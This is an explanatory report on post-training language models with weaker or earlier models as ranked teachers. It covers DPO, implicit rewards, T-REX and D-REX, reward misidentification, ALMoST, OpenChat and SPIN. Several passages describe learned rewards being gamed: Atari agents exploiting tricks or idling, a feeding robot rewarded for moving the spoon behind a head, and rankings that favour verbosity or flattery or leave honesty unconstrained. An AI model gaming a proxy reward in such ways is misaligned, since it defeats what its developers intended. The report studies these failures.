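# Using earlier and weaker models as teachers of known lower quality in post-training

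## What does it mean to learn from a model known to be worse?

Given any stretch of text, a large language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build the model in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is all the training after that, which developers use to make the model useful, capable and well behaved.

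Post-training needs examples of good behaviour or judgements about behaviour, and both cost money. Some methods get part of this data from text by models the developers already know are worse, such as an older version of the model in training or a smaller model from the same family. They mostly learn by comparing that text with a better model's text, not by copying it. If model C generally writes better responses than model R, the differences between their responses give some information about what makes a response better, and training can push a third model in that direction, perhaps beyond C.

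### Stages and checkpoints

A model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, change throughout training. Developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint is a complete model that anyone with the file can run.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes SFT as the same procedure as pretraining on a smaller and better dataset. For a prompt $x$ and an example response with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, training minimizes

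$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model, or "policy" in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Minimizing this loss makes the example more probable, whatever the example is worth. A bad response in an SFT dataset is simply a bad example to imitate. Developers can have the model write several responses, keep the best and fine-tune on that one, a procedure known as rejection sampling, but as Patel points out, the discarded responses then teach nothing about what to avoid.

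Preference data include the discarded responses. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled chosen and the worse one rejected. The labels may come from people or from another model, and they are less reliable than a mathematics answer key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The most common way to train on such pairs without a separate reward model is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose mathematics is covered below. Many developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses, a reward function scores them and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When the score comes from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, the method is called RL with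 verifiable rewards.

The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI went through these stages in this order, and the institute released the checkpoints along with the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores after each stage. Four of the tests show how uneven the progress is.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
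|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, graded by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The checkpoint after RL beats the earlier DPO checkpoint on most of the tests. On PopQA, though, the DPO checkpoint scores five points higher. Repeated runs of that test differ by only about 0.16 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

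### A supply of worse models, and what their rank is worth

Model development produces worse models as a by-product. Every training run leaves earlier checkpoints behind, and any model trained with RL has a pre-RL predecessor. For open models, the whole chain is often public. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists ten such chains, the longest of which runs from the base model of OLMo 2 1B through SFT, DPO and a first round of RL to the final release. Developers also publish models in several sizes, such as the seven in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct family, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

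Ranking the responses also costs almost nothing. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that it costs about $10,000 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the responses for the open preference dataset of the model Tülu 3. They replaced the grader with a rule that marks the larger model's response as the chosen one. A graded teacher is a model that developers use in this way, together with its known rank against another model.

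A model that is worse overall can still write the better response to a particular prompt. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o re-label pairs written by the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time. The judge is fallible too, and they cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators around 65% of the time. An earlier checkpoint of a model can likewise solve problems that the final one gets wrong. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) followed Qwen2.5 models through fine-tuning and found that some earlier checkpoint had solved between 6.4% and 56.1% of the problems the final model got wrong, depending on the model and the test.

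Sometimes the weaker model is better at a whole kind of task. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On average, the post-trained models' answers were worse at telling the two apart, although their internal states contained the information. Post-training had the opposite effect on judging whether negated statements were true, improving the answers of several base models that had done poorly. In this literature, "better" means better on average over some set of tests, and the rest of this report uses the word in the same loose sense.

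### Four ways to use a worse model

The obvious way to learn from a model is to imitate it. This works when the teacher is better than the student and tends to make the student worse when it is not. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7 on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems to match a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The student's score fell to about 50.

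Developers can instead pair the worse model with a better one. They collect both models' responses to the same prompts, then label the better model's response as chosen and the worse model's as rejected. Both models may be weaker than the student, as in the case Geng and colleagues studied.

A single teacher known to be weaker is enough if its outputs are used only as rejected responses. The chosen responses come from a better source. In self-play fine-tuning, for example, humans write the chosen responses and the model's previous version generates the rejected ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists an earlier checkpoint among the possible sources of rejected responses, and warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse habits of refusal or formatting without improving subtle truthfulness.

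Finally, developers who have the worse model itself, and not just its text, can subtract its log-probabilities from those of a better model. Feng and colleagues do this with a small model, subtracting its log-probabilities before RL from those after RL. The difference is the policy shift, which is positive for responses that RL made more probable and negative for those it made less probable. They then train a larger student to raise the probability of responses with a positive shift.

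Ranking, rejecting and subtracting look like quite different procedures. In the idealized mathematics they lead to one formula.

### From preferences to a policy

Suppose that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options, gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

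Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

The older way of using preferences was to fit such a score to the pairs and then train the model to earn a high score without drifting too far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint. The limit on drift has a practical reason. In Patel's example, a reward model that has only ever compared good responses with different formatting will give high marks to well-formatted nonsense, and a model trained hard against it will produce that. The objective is therefore to maximize

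$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

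where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and vanishes only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Taking logarithms gives the identity

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

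The reward equals the scaled log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference, up to a constant for each prompt. Any two models define such a score for every response, even if no one fitted a reward. This score is usually called the implicit reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the identity to skip the reward model. They put it into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels, and obtained a loss in terms of the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ alone:

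$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. Each training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order.

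### When two models write all the pairs

Nothing in this loss requires a judge who has read the responses. Let C write every chosen response and R every rejected one, independently of each other, and write $p_C$ and $p_R$ for their probabilities. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, derived the reward that such data contain. Imagine seeing two responses $y$ and $y'$ in random order and guessing which one C wrote. By Bayes' rule,

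$$P(\text{C wrote } y) = \frac{p_C(y)\,p_R(y')}{p_C(y)\,p_R(y') + p_C(y')\,p_R(y)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} - \log\frac{p_C(y')}{p_R(y')}\right).$$

This is a Bradley-Terry model with the score $r = \log(p_C/p_R)$. The best-fitting reward thus measures how much more likely C is than R to write a given response. Quality comes in at one point only, when the developer decides which model gets the role of C. Substituting the score into the formula for the optimum gives

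$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached the same expression in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by minimizing the DPO loss directly, without assuming that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The policy shift also leads to this expression. In Feng and colleagues' idealized objective, the optimal student's probabilities are its starting probabilities times the ratio of the small model's probabilities after RL to those before, with the ratio raised to a power that the drift penalty sets.

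If R is also the reference and $\beta = 1$, then $p_R$ cancels and the optimum is C itself. Pan and colleagues take this case as support for their view that a model cannot reasonably be expected to end up much better than its chosen responses. But the cancellation requires R to be the reference. If the reference is a third model, the formula does not limit the optimum to the quality of C. The formula can also be solved for the rejected responses. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) shows that if the chosen responses come from the reference, then for any target policy and any $\beta$, exactly one distribution of rejected responses makes that policy the optimum. That distribution is the reference tilted away from the target.

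A small example shows what the formula does to a single trait. Let 20% of C's responses have the trait, 10% of R's and 15% of the student's, let the student's starting point be the reference, and suppose that C and R differ in nothing else. With $\beta = 1$, the weight of responses with the trait becomes $0.15 \times 0.20/0.10 = 0.300$, and the weight of those without it becomes $0.85 \times 0.80/0.90 \approx 0.756$. The trait's share after training is

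$$\frac{0.300}{0.300 + 0.756} \approx 28\%.$$

The student started between its two teachers and ends above both. This is extrapolation, since the student moves in the direction from the worse teacher to the better one and ends up past the better one. A smaller $\beta$ moves the student further, to 47% at $\beta = 0.5$. If C has the trait in 10% of its responses and R in 20%, the student drops to about 7%, below both. If C and R show the trait equally often, the ratio is one and the student stays at 15% whether the trait is good or bad, so training would not correct a fault that all three models share equally.

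The trait could be checking a calculation before answering. It could equally be flattering the user, and the arithmetic would be the same.

These figures describe an ideal optimum that real training does not reach, so the 28% is best read as indicating the direction of the change, not its size. Stephan and colleagues confirmed the formula in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, using a hundred million sampled pairs, or about ten thousand for every ordered combination of two actions. A real preference dataset has perhaps a few hundred thousand prompts, each with an astronomical number of possible responses. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO exerts no push on a response missing from the data, but this result fits a table of separate probabilities better than a neural network, where responses share parameters and training on one changes the probabilities of many others. A correct ranking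 also does not guarantee a gain. When Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on pairs with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as C and the 32-billion or 14-billion one as R, the student got worse, and the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training.

The traits a model learns in that direction depend on all the differences between C and R. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) divides the features of a response into those a developer wants the model to prefer, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and those to which it should be indifferent, such as length, formatting and style. The ratio $p_C/p_R$ does not separate the two kinds. A larger or later model may be more accurate than a smaller or earlier one, but also wordier or quicker to agree with a user who is wrong, and the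 label "better" covers all these differences. It therefore leaves open which of them the developers intended.

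## Can a learner surpass its demonstrators if it knows only their order?

Researchers in robotics and game playing faced this ambiguity before language-model developers did. Their agents move through a series of states, such as the successive screens of a video game. The policy chooses actions instead of tokens, the reward function scores states instead of responses, and one run is called a trajectory. For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward function, so people demonstrate the task instead. The demonstrations may be poor, because someone who knows how a household chore should turn out can still be clumsy at guiding a robot arm through it.

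### Why imitation has a ceiling

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It is the robotics counterpart of supervised fine-tuning, and it too copies the demonstrator's mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks more promising. It infers a reward function from the demonstrations, and an agent trained on this reward could in principle pursue the demonstrator's goal more skilfully than the demonstrator did. But the standard algorithms look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. If the demonstrator drives a simulated car at half speed, these algorithms will tend to find a reward under which half speed is about optimal. The problem also has degenerate solutions, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

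Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if it knows in advance which features of a state add to the true reward and which subtract from it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) replaces this prior knowledge with a ranking of the demonstrations. Features that become more common from the worst demonstration to the best probably add to the reward, so an agent can seek more of them than any demonstration contained.

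### T-REX

Their method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation or T-REX, starts from trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ in order from worst to best. A neural network $\hat r_\theta$ assigns a reward to each state, and the sum over a trajectory serves as its score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r_\theta(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r_\theta(s)} + e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r_\theta(s)}},$$

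which pushes the total reward of the better trajectory above that of the worse one. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it gives every pair even odds.

Twelve trajectories yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on raw images. T-REX therefore compares short snippets, each of which inherits the rank of its trajectory. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. They also required that the snippet from the better trajectory never begin earlier than the one from the worse trajectory. This favours rewards that rise as a game goes on, which adds a little knowledge about games beyond the ranking.

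In the last step, an agent trains on the learned reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, for 50 million frames in the Atari experiments. It never receives the true score. The researchers also blanked out the score and remaining lives on the screen so the reward network could not read them.

Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score and used twelve checkpoints saved during training as the demonstrators, recording one game from each. They ranked these games by true score, and in a second experiment had crowd workers rank them by watching pairs of videos.

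| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Pairs the workers ranked correctly | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

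Trained on the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. By contrast, a cloning method scored below the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL, a leading imitation algorithm at the time, did so in all but one. Trained on the workers' noisy ranking, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games.

The scores are somewhat inflated, since each comes from the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires the true score. The most striking result, on Q*bert, is also the least informative. The learned reward predicted true scores poorly for play better than the demonstrations, and the agent did well because it found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that no demonstration contained. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a decisive result. On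 Hero, a maze game with several objectives, T-REX scored zero. The clearest evidence comes from Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where the learned reward correctly predicted the scores of games played much better than any in the training data.

In a robot simulator, the task was to move forward as fast as possible. T-REX learned from the 24 worst runs of a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah. The best of those runs covered 90 units of distance, and the T-REX agent covered 143, compared with 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. For the four-legged Ant, the T-REX agent covered only 7 units, compared with 55 in the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues then replaced the true ranking with the assumption that later checkpoints were better than earlier ones. HalfCheetah reached 155 units on the same set of runs, and most other results were also close to those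 with the true ranking, although Ant fell to 1. So on these simple tasks, the time order of an agent's own checkpoints could replace a judge's ranking.

### D-REX makes its own ranking

A developer may have only one demonstration, or several of about the same quality. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) addresses this case with Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, or D-REX, which clones the demonstrator and then deliberately makes the clone play worse by replacing each action with a random one with probability $\epsilon$. On Atari, the researchers recorded 20 games at each of five noise levels between 2% and 100%. They ranked every game with less noise above every game with more, and passed the rankings to T-REX. The method assumes that the clone plays better than chance and gets steadily worse as the noise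 increases, which the researchers found to be roughly true in their tests.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. HalfCheetah's return rose from 188 to 973 and Breakout's score from 59 to 95, while Pong's fell from 14 to −9.5. Since noisy players tend to lose early, the learned reward might only have rewarded staying alive. To check this, the researchers trained an agent on a reward of one point per time step, and D-REX outscored it in every Atari game except Pong.

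They also derived a condition under which a learner must beat its demonstrator. Let the learned reward be $\hat R(s) = w^{T}\phi(s)$, a weighted sum of features of the state in which the absolute weights add up to at most one. Let the true reward be $R^*(s) = \hat R(s) + \varepsilon(s)$, where $\varepsilon(s)$ is the error. Write $J(\cdot)$ for the expected true return when each later step counts for a factor $\gamma < 1$ less than the one before, $\pi^*$ for the best possible policy, $\hat\pi$ for the learned one and $D$ for the demonstrations. Then $J(\hat\pi) > J(D)$ is certain if

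$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \lVert \Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi} \rVert_\infty + \frac{2\,\lVert \varepsilon \rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\Phi_\pi$ is the discounted total of each feature that policy $\pi$ accumulates and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ takes the largest absolute value.

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and the right side is an upper bound on how far the learner falls short of it. The first term on the right covers the difference between the features that the learner and the best policy accumulate, and the second covers the largest error in the learned reward, summed over time. The learner surpasses the demonstrator if its shortfall is smaller.

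The theorem is modest. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it multiplies the largest reward error by 200, and nobody can check its condition without knowing the true reward. It also concerns the average demonstration, whereas the experiments used the harder standard of the best one. Rankings do not appear in the theorem and matter only insofar as they make $\varepsilon$ small, for which an order provides limited information. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) gives an example of what an order leaves out. Runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise produce the same D-REX labels as runs with 0%, 1% and 100%, although the middle run is mediocre in the first set and presumably almost perfect in the second.

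### Three demonstrations, three features

Missing step sizes are a lesser problem than features that rise together. Suppose a developer has three responses from an assistant, in order from worst to best. Their task success is 1, 2 and 3. Their verbosity is also 1, 2 and 3. All three are equally honest. Let the reward be

$$R = w_s \cdot \text{success} + w_v \cdot \text{verbosity} + w_h \cdot \text{honesty}.$$

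The second response beats the first by $w_s + w_v$, the third beats the second by the same amount, and the third beats the first by twice as much. Honesty cancels in every comparison. With $a = w_s + w_v$, the T-REX loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(2a).$$

Any two rewards with the same $a$ fit the ranking equally well, even if they score a new response differently. For example, a response P could have success 4 and verbosity 2, and a rambling response Q could have success 1 and verbosity 10, with both as honest as the others.

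| Weights on success, verbosity, honesty | Loss | Reward for P | Reward for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 10 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 5.5 |
| −1, 2, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 19 |

The last reward penalizes success but fits the ranking as well as the first does. Gradient training from zero weights would move the first two weights by equal amounts, as in the third row, so the learned reward would favor the rambling response.

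If honesty is constant across the demonstrations, the loss is the same whether its weight is 5 or −5, and gradient training leaves the weight where it started. Brown and colleagues suggest in the D-REX paper that a learner can ignore a feature that is equally common at all noise levels, since it probably has no effect on the true reward. That is sensible for the background colour of a video game. But honesty may be constant because every demonstrator was honest or because they all told the same lie, and the ranking is the same in both cases. With a weight of zero, an agent that searches freely for reward loses none by becoming less honest, and it will do so if that slightly increases success or verbosity. The drift penalty in DPO gives some protection, but T-REX has no such penalty.

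More pairs help only if they exclude different weights. Each ranked pair excludes the weights that would put it in the wrong order, and Brown and colleagues calculate that each randomly chosen pair would exclude about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven would exclude 99%. The three pairs in the example all impose the same condition, $w_s + w_v > 0$, and together exclude only half. A fourth response with success 3 and verbosity 1, ranked above the second, would add the condition $w_s > w_v$. Only a pair whose responses differ in honesty could constrain $w_h$.

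A learner can keep many rewards that fit the ranking instead of choosing one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, froze all but the last layer of a reward network and sampled that layer's weights in proportion to how well they fit the ranking. Their method, Bayesian REX (B-REX), drew 100,000 such rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. A developer can then look at both a policy's average predicted return and the 5th percentile, which is the return under an unfavourable reward that still fits the data.

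They tested this on a real case of the verbosity problem. In Beam Rider, better checkpoints also played longer games, so they built a policy that scores zero points by doing nothing and surviving until the emulator stops. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best checkpoint. But its 5th-percentile return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best checkpoint, which showed that the high average was misleading.

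In Breakout the warning was less reliable. The do-nothing policy's 5th percentile was 1.0, slightly better than that of the weakest real player, while a policy that played very well got −370 because its games looked nothing like the demonstrations. When the researchers added one game from each policy to the ranking, in the correct order, both estimates came out right. An uncertainty estimate can thus show that a ranking leaves a policy's quality unclear, but here it took new comparisons to resolve the uncertainty.

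### Accurate on pairs, wrong about the goal

A developer who trains a reward on ranked pairs will normally test it on pairs it has not seen. In the three-feature example, this test would not reveal whether the reward relied on verbosity if the new pairs came from the same source, because verbosity would predict them perfectly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how bad the result can be. Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that merely accompanies the true cause in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a well-known case from the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end and agents could learn to run right instead of fetching it.

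Tien and colleagues used simulated robot tasks with a known true reward. They made runs of varying quality by adding noise to an expert policy, as in D-REX, and ranked them without error by the true reward. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 pairs from 324 runs. They trained a reward network on these pairs and a policy on the learned reward, then compared this policy's success with that of a policy trained on the true reward.

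| Task | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm's tip to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks the learned reward rated the failing policy above the successful one, so poor training of the policies does not explain the failures. The Reacher arm folded up and spun because fast movement had been slightly correlated with high reward in the training runs. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost every training run, and the network learned to give more reward for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance becomes negative on the far side of the mouth, so the robot received extra reward for moving the spoon behind the person's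 head.

More data of the same kind helped unevenly. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success in the feeding task from 5.7% to 60.3%, but only from 0% to 1.3% in itch scratching. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on Reacher but didn't help with feeding, where the misleading quantity was part of the true reward. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network in another feeding experiment, success dropped from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it. They also tried penalizing the policy for leaving the states in the training data, much as the drift penalty does for language models, and performance got worse. This penalty relied on a fixed classifier, which the policy apparently learned to exploit too.

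T-REX may have succeeded because an order can be enough when one visible quantity accounts for nearly all of the quality. Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, where the learned reward roughly matched the true one on the two larger datasets. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Their use of noisy runs is unlikely to explain why their other results differ from T-REX's, since on Reacher they found noisy runs as good as or better than runs from successive checkpoints to learn from. Writing a good answer to an open question is probably more like the task of feeding a person than like HalfCheetah.

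### The first transfers to language models

In 2023 two groups applied the idea to chatbots. Kim, Bae and colleagues, in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, wanted to train a reward model without human labels or help from a commercial model. They assumed that larger models, given more and better examples in the prompt, write better responses. For each question they collected responses from five set-ups of Meta's LLaMA models. The top-ranked set-up was the 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written example conversations, and the lowest was the 7-billion-parameter model with one ordinary example. They trained a reward model on pairs of responses ranked this way and used it to pick the best of four answers from the top set-up. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student, named ALMoST, on those answers and trained it further with reinforcement learning.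 In 2025 Geng and colleagues again ranked responses by model size, but did not use a reward model.

Kim and colleagues concede that their assumptions "are often wrong" for individual responses, and they filtered the pairs in two ways. One filter discarded responses with phrases such as "I don't know", and pairs whose chosen response was unusually short and also shorter than the rejected one. The other kept a pair only if a second reward model, trained on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, ranked the two responses in the assumed order. About 13,000 pairs remained.

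The raw order was a poor training signal without the filters, which added the researchers' own knowledge of what bad responses look like. On pairs that humans had labelled for helpfulness, the reward model agreed with the human choice 65.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for one trained on the full set of human labels. Agreement fell to 63.3% without the StackExchange filter and to 55.5% without the phrase and length filter, which is worse than the 59.4% from always picking the longer response.

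They also tested the assumed order directly by having GPT-4 compare each set-up with Alpaca, another 7-billion-parameter model, in 160 judgements. Larger models won more often with the same kind of prompt, and extra examples helped a little. The quality of the examples mattered most. The smallest model won 52 times with the careful examples, more than the largest model's 39 wins with the ordinary ones. This did not contradict the ranking, in which only the largest model received the careful examples. But the researchers had written those examples to elicit answers that were both more faithful and longer, so length and quality rose together at the top of the ranking, as in the three-feature example.

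The student seems to have surpassed its demonstrators. The best of the five set-ups won 77 of its 160 comparisons with Alpaca (48%), while the much smaller student won 54% after fine-tuning alone. The student won only 40% when the reward model did not select the training answers, so the ranking helped considerably. Later reinforcement learning improved helpfulness and resistance to common misconceptions, but accuracy on honesty questions, which mainly test expressing uncertainty, fell from 65.6% to 62.3%. A filter that removed "I don't know" may have contributed to the drop, but the honesty questions are only part of a 221-question benchmark, the drop amounts to about two of them, and the reward model itself scored 78.7% on the same questions.

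In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used the order without making any pairs. They had about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, some 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. During fine-tuning, they put a tag naming the source model in front of each turn and gave GPT-3.5 conversations a tenth of the weight of GPT-4 conversations. Afterwards, they always prompted the student with the GPT-4 tag.

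They derived this procedure, called C-RLFT, from the same kind of objective as DPO, with one fixed reward for each source. For a source $c$ with reward $r_c$ and response distribution $\pi_c$, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_c(y \mid x, c)\, e^{r_c/\beta}.$$

The reward is the same for every response from one source, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, leaving only $\pi_c$. With the GPT-4 tag, the ideal student is therefore a copy of GPT-4, and the objective does not favor surpassing it. The worse conversations can help only indirectly, when what the network learns from them carries over to the better ones.

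They did help a good deal. The figures are the student's average win rates on three chat benchmarks.

| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Tags and weights | 77.3% |
| Tags only | 74.0% |
| Weights only | 60.5% |
| Neither | 52.7% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8% |

Compared with training on the GPT-4 conversations alone, adding the GPT-3.5 conversations without labels lowered the student's score by about 12 points, while adding them with tags and weights raised it by about 13. On the same benchmarks, GPT-3.5 scored 62.0% and GPT-4 scored 89.3%, so the student surpassed its weaker teacher but stayed well below the stronger one, as the formula would suggest.

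Wang and colleagues did not filter individual conversations by quality. To test their assumed order of the sources, they had GPT-4 score 128 randomly chosen conversations from each. GPT-4's own conversations scored higher overall, though the scores overlapped somewhat. This is a weak test, because GPT-4 had written half of the conversations it judged and the two samples answered different questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judging quality by source may be too simple, and suggest rewards that reflect the quality of each conversation.

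## What happens when a model is trained against its own earlier versions?

The students in the 2023 experiments learned from a fixed set of sources, which the researchers ranked once. Training can also update the worse source each round by using the model from the previous round. Game programs have long improved by playing against copies of themselves. In Go, the rules decide who has won, so the result of each game doesn't depend on the program's own judgment. Conversation has no such rules, and the methods for chatbots differ mainly in what they use instead.

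### SPIN and its stopping point

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used a fine-tuning dataset a second time. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and repeats three steps:

1. The current model answers prompts from the dataset.
2. Its answers become the rejected responses, and the dataset's own answers to the same prompts become the chosen ones.
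3. A copy of the current model trains on these pairs and becomes the current model for the next round.

Chen and colleagues describe this training as a game between two versions of one model. The new version learns to tell the dataset's answers from its predecessor's, which gets harder as the predecessor improves. It tells them apart using its own implicit reward, so learning to do so also changes what it writes.

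Let $p_t$ be the model after round $t$, $y$ the dataset's answer and $y'$ the answer by $p_t$. The next version minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, where the previous version of the model both generates the rejected responses and serves as the reference model.

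Training reaches a natural stopping point when the model's answers follow exactly the same distribution as the dataset's, because no change to the model can then lower the expected loss. In that case $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, so any pair is as likely to appear in the reverse order. The average loss over the two orders is $\tfrac12(\ell(z)+\ell(-z))$. Because $\ell$ is convex, this is at least $\ell(0)$, the loss of a model that doesn't change. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the two distributions differ, then for a suitable $\lambda$ some change lowers the loss. Both results assume that the network can represent the data distribution.

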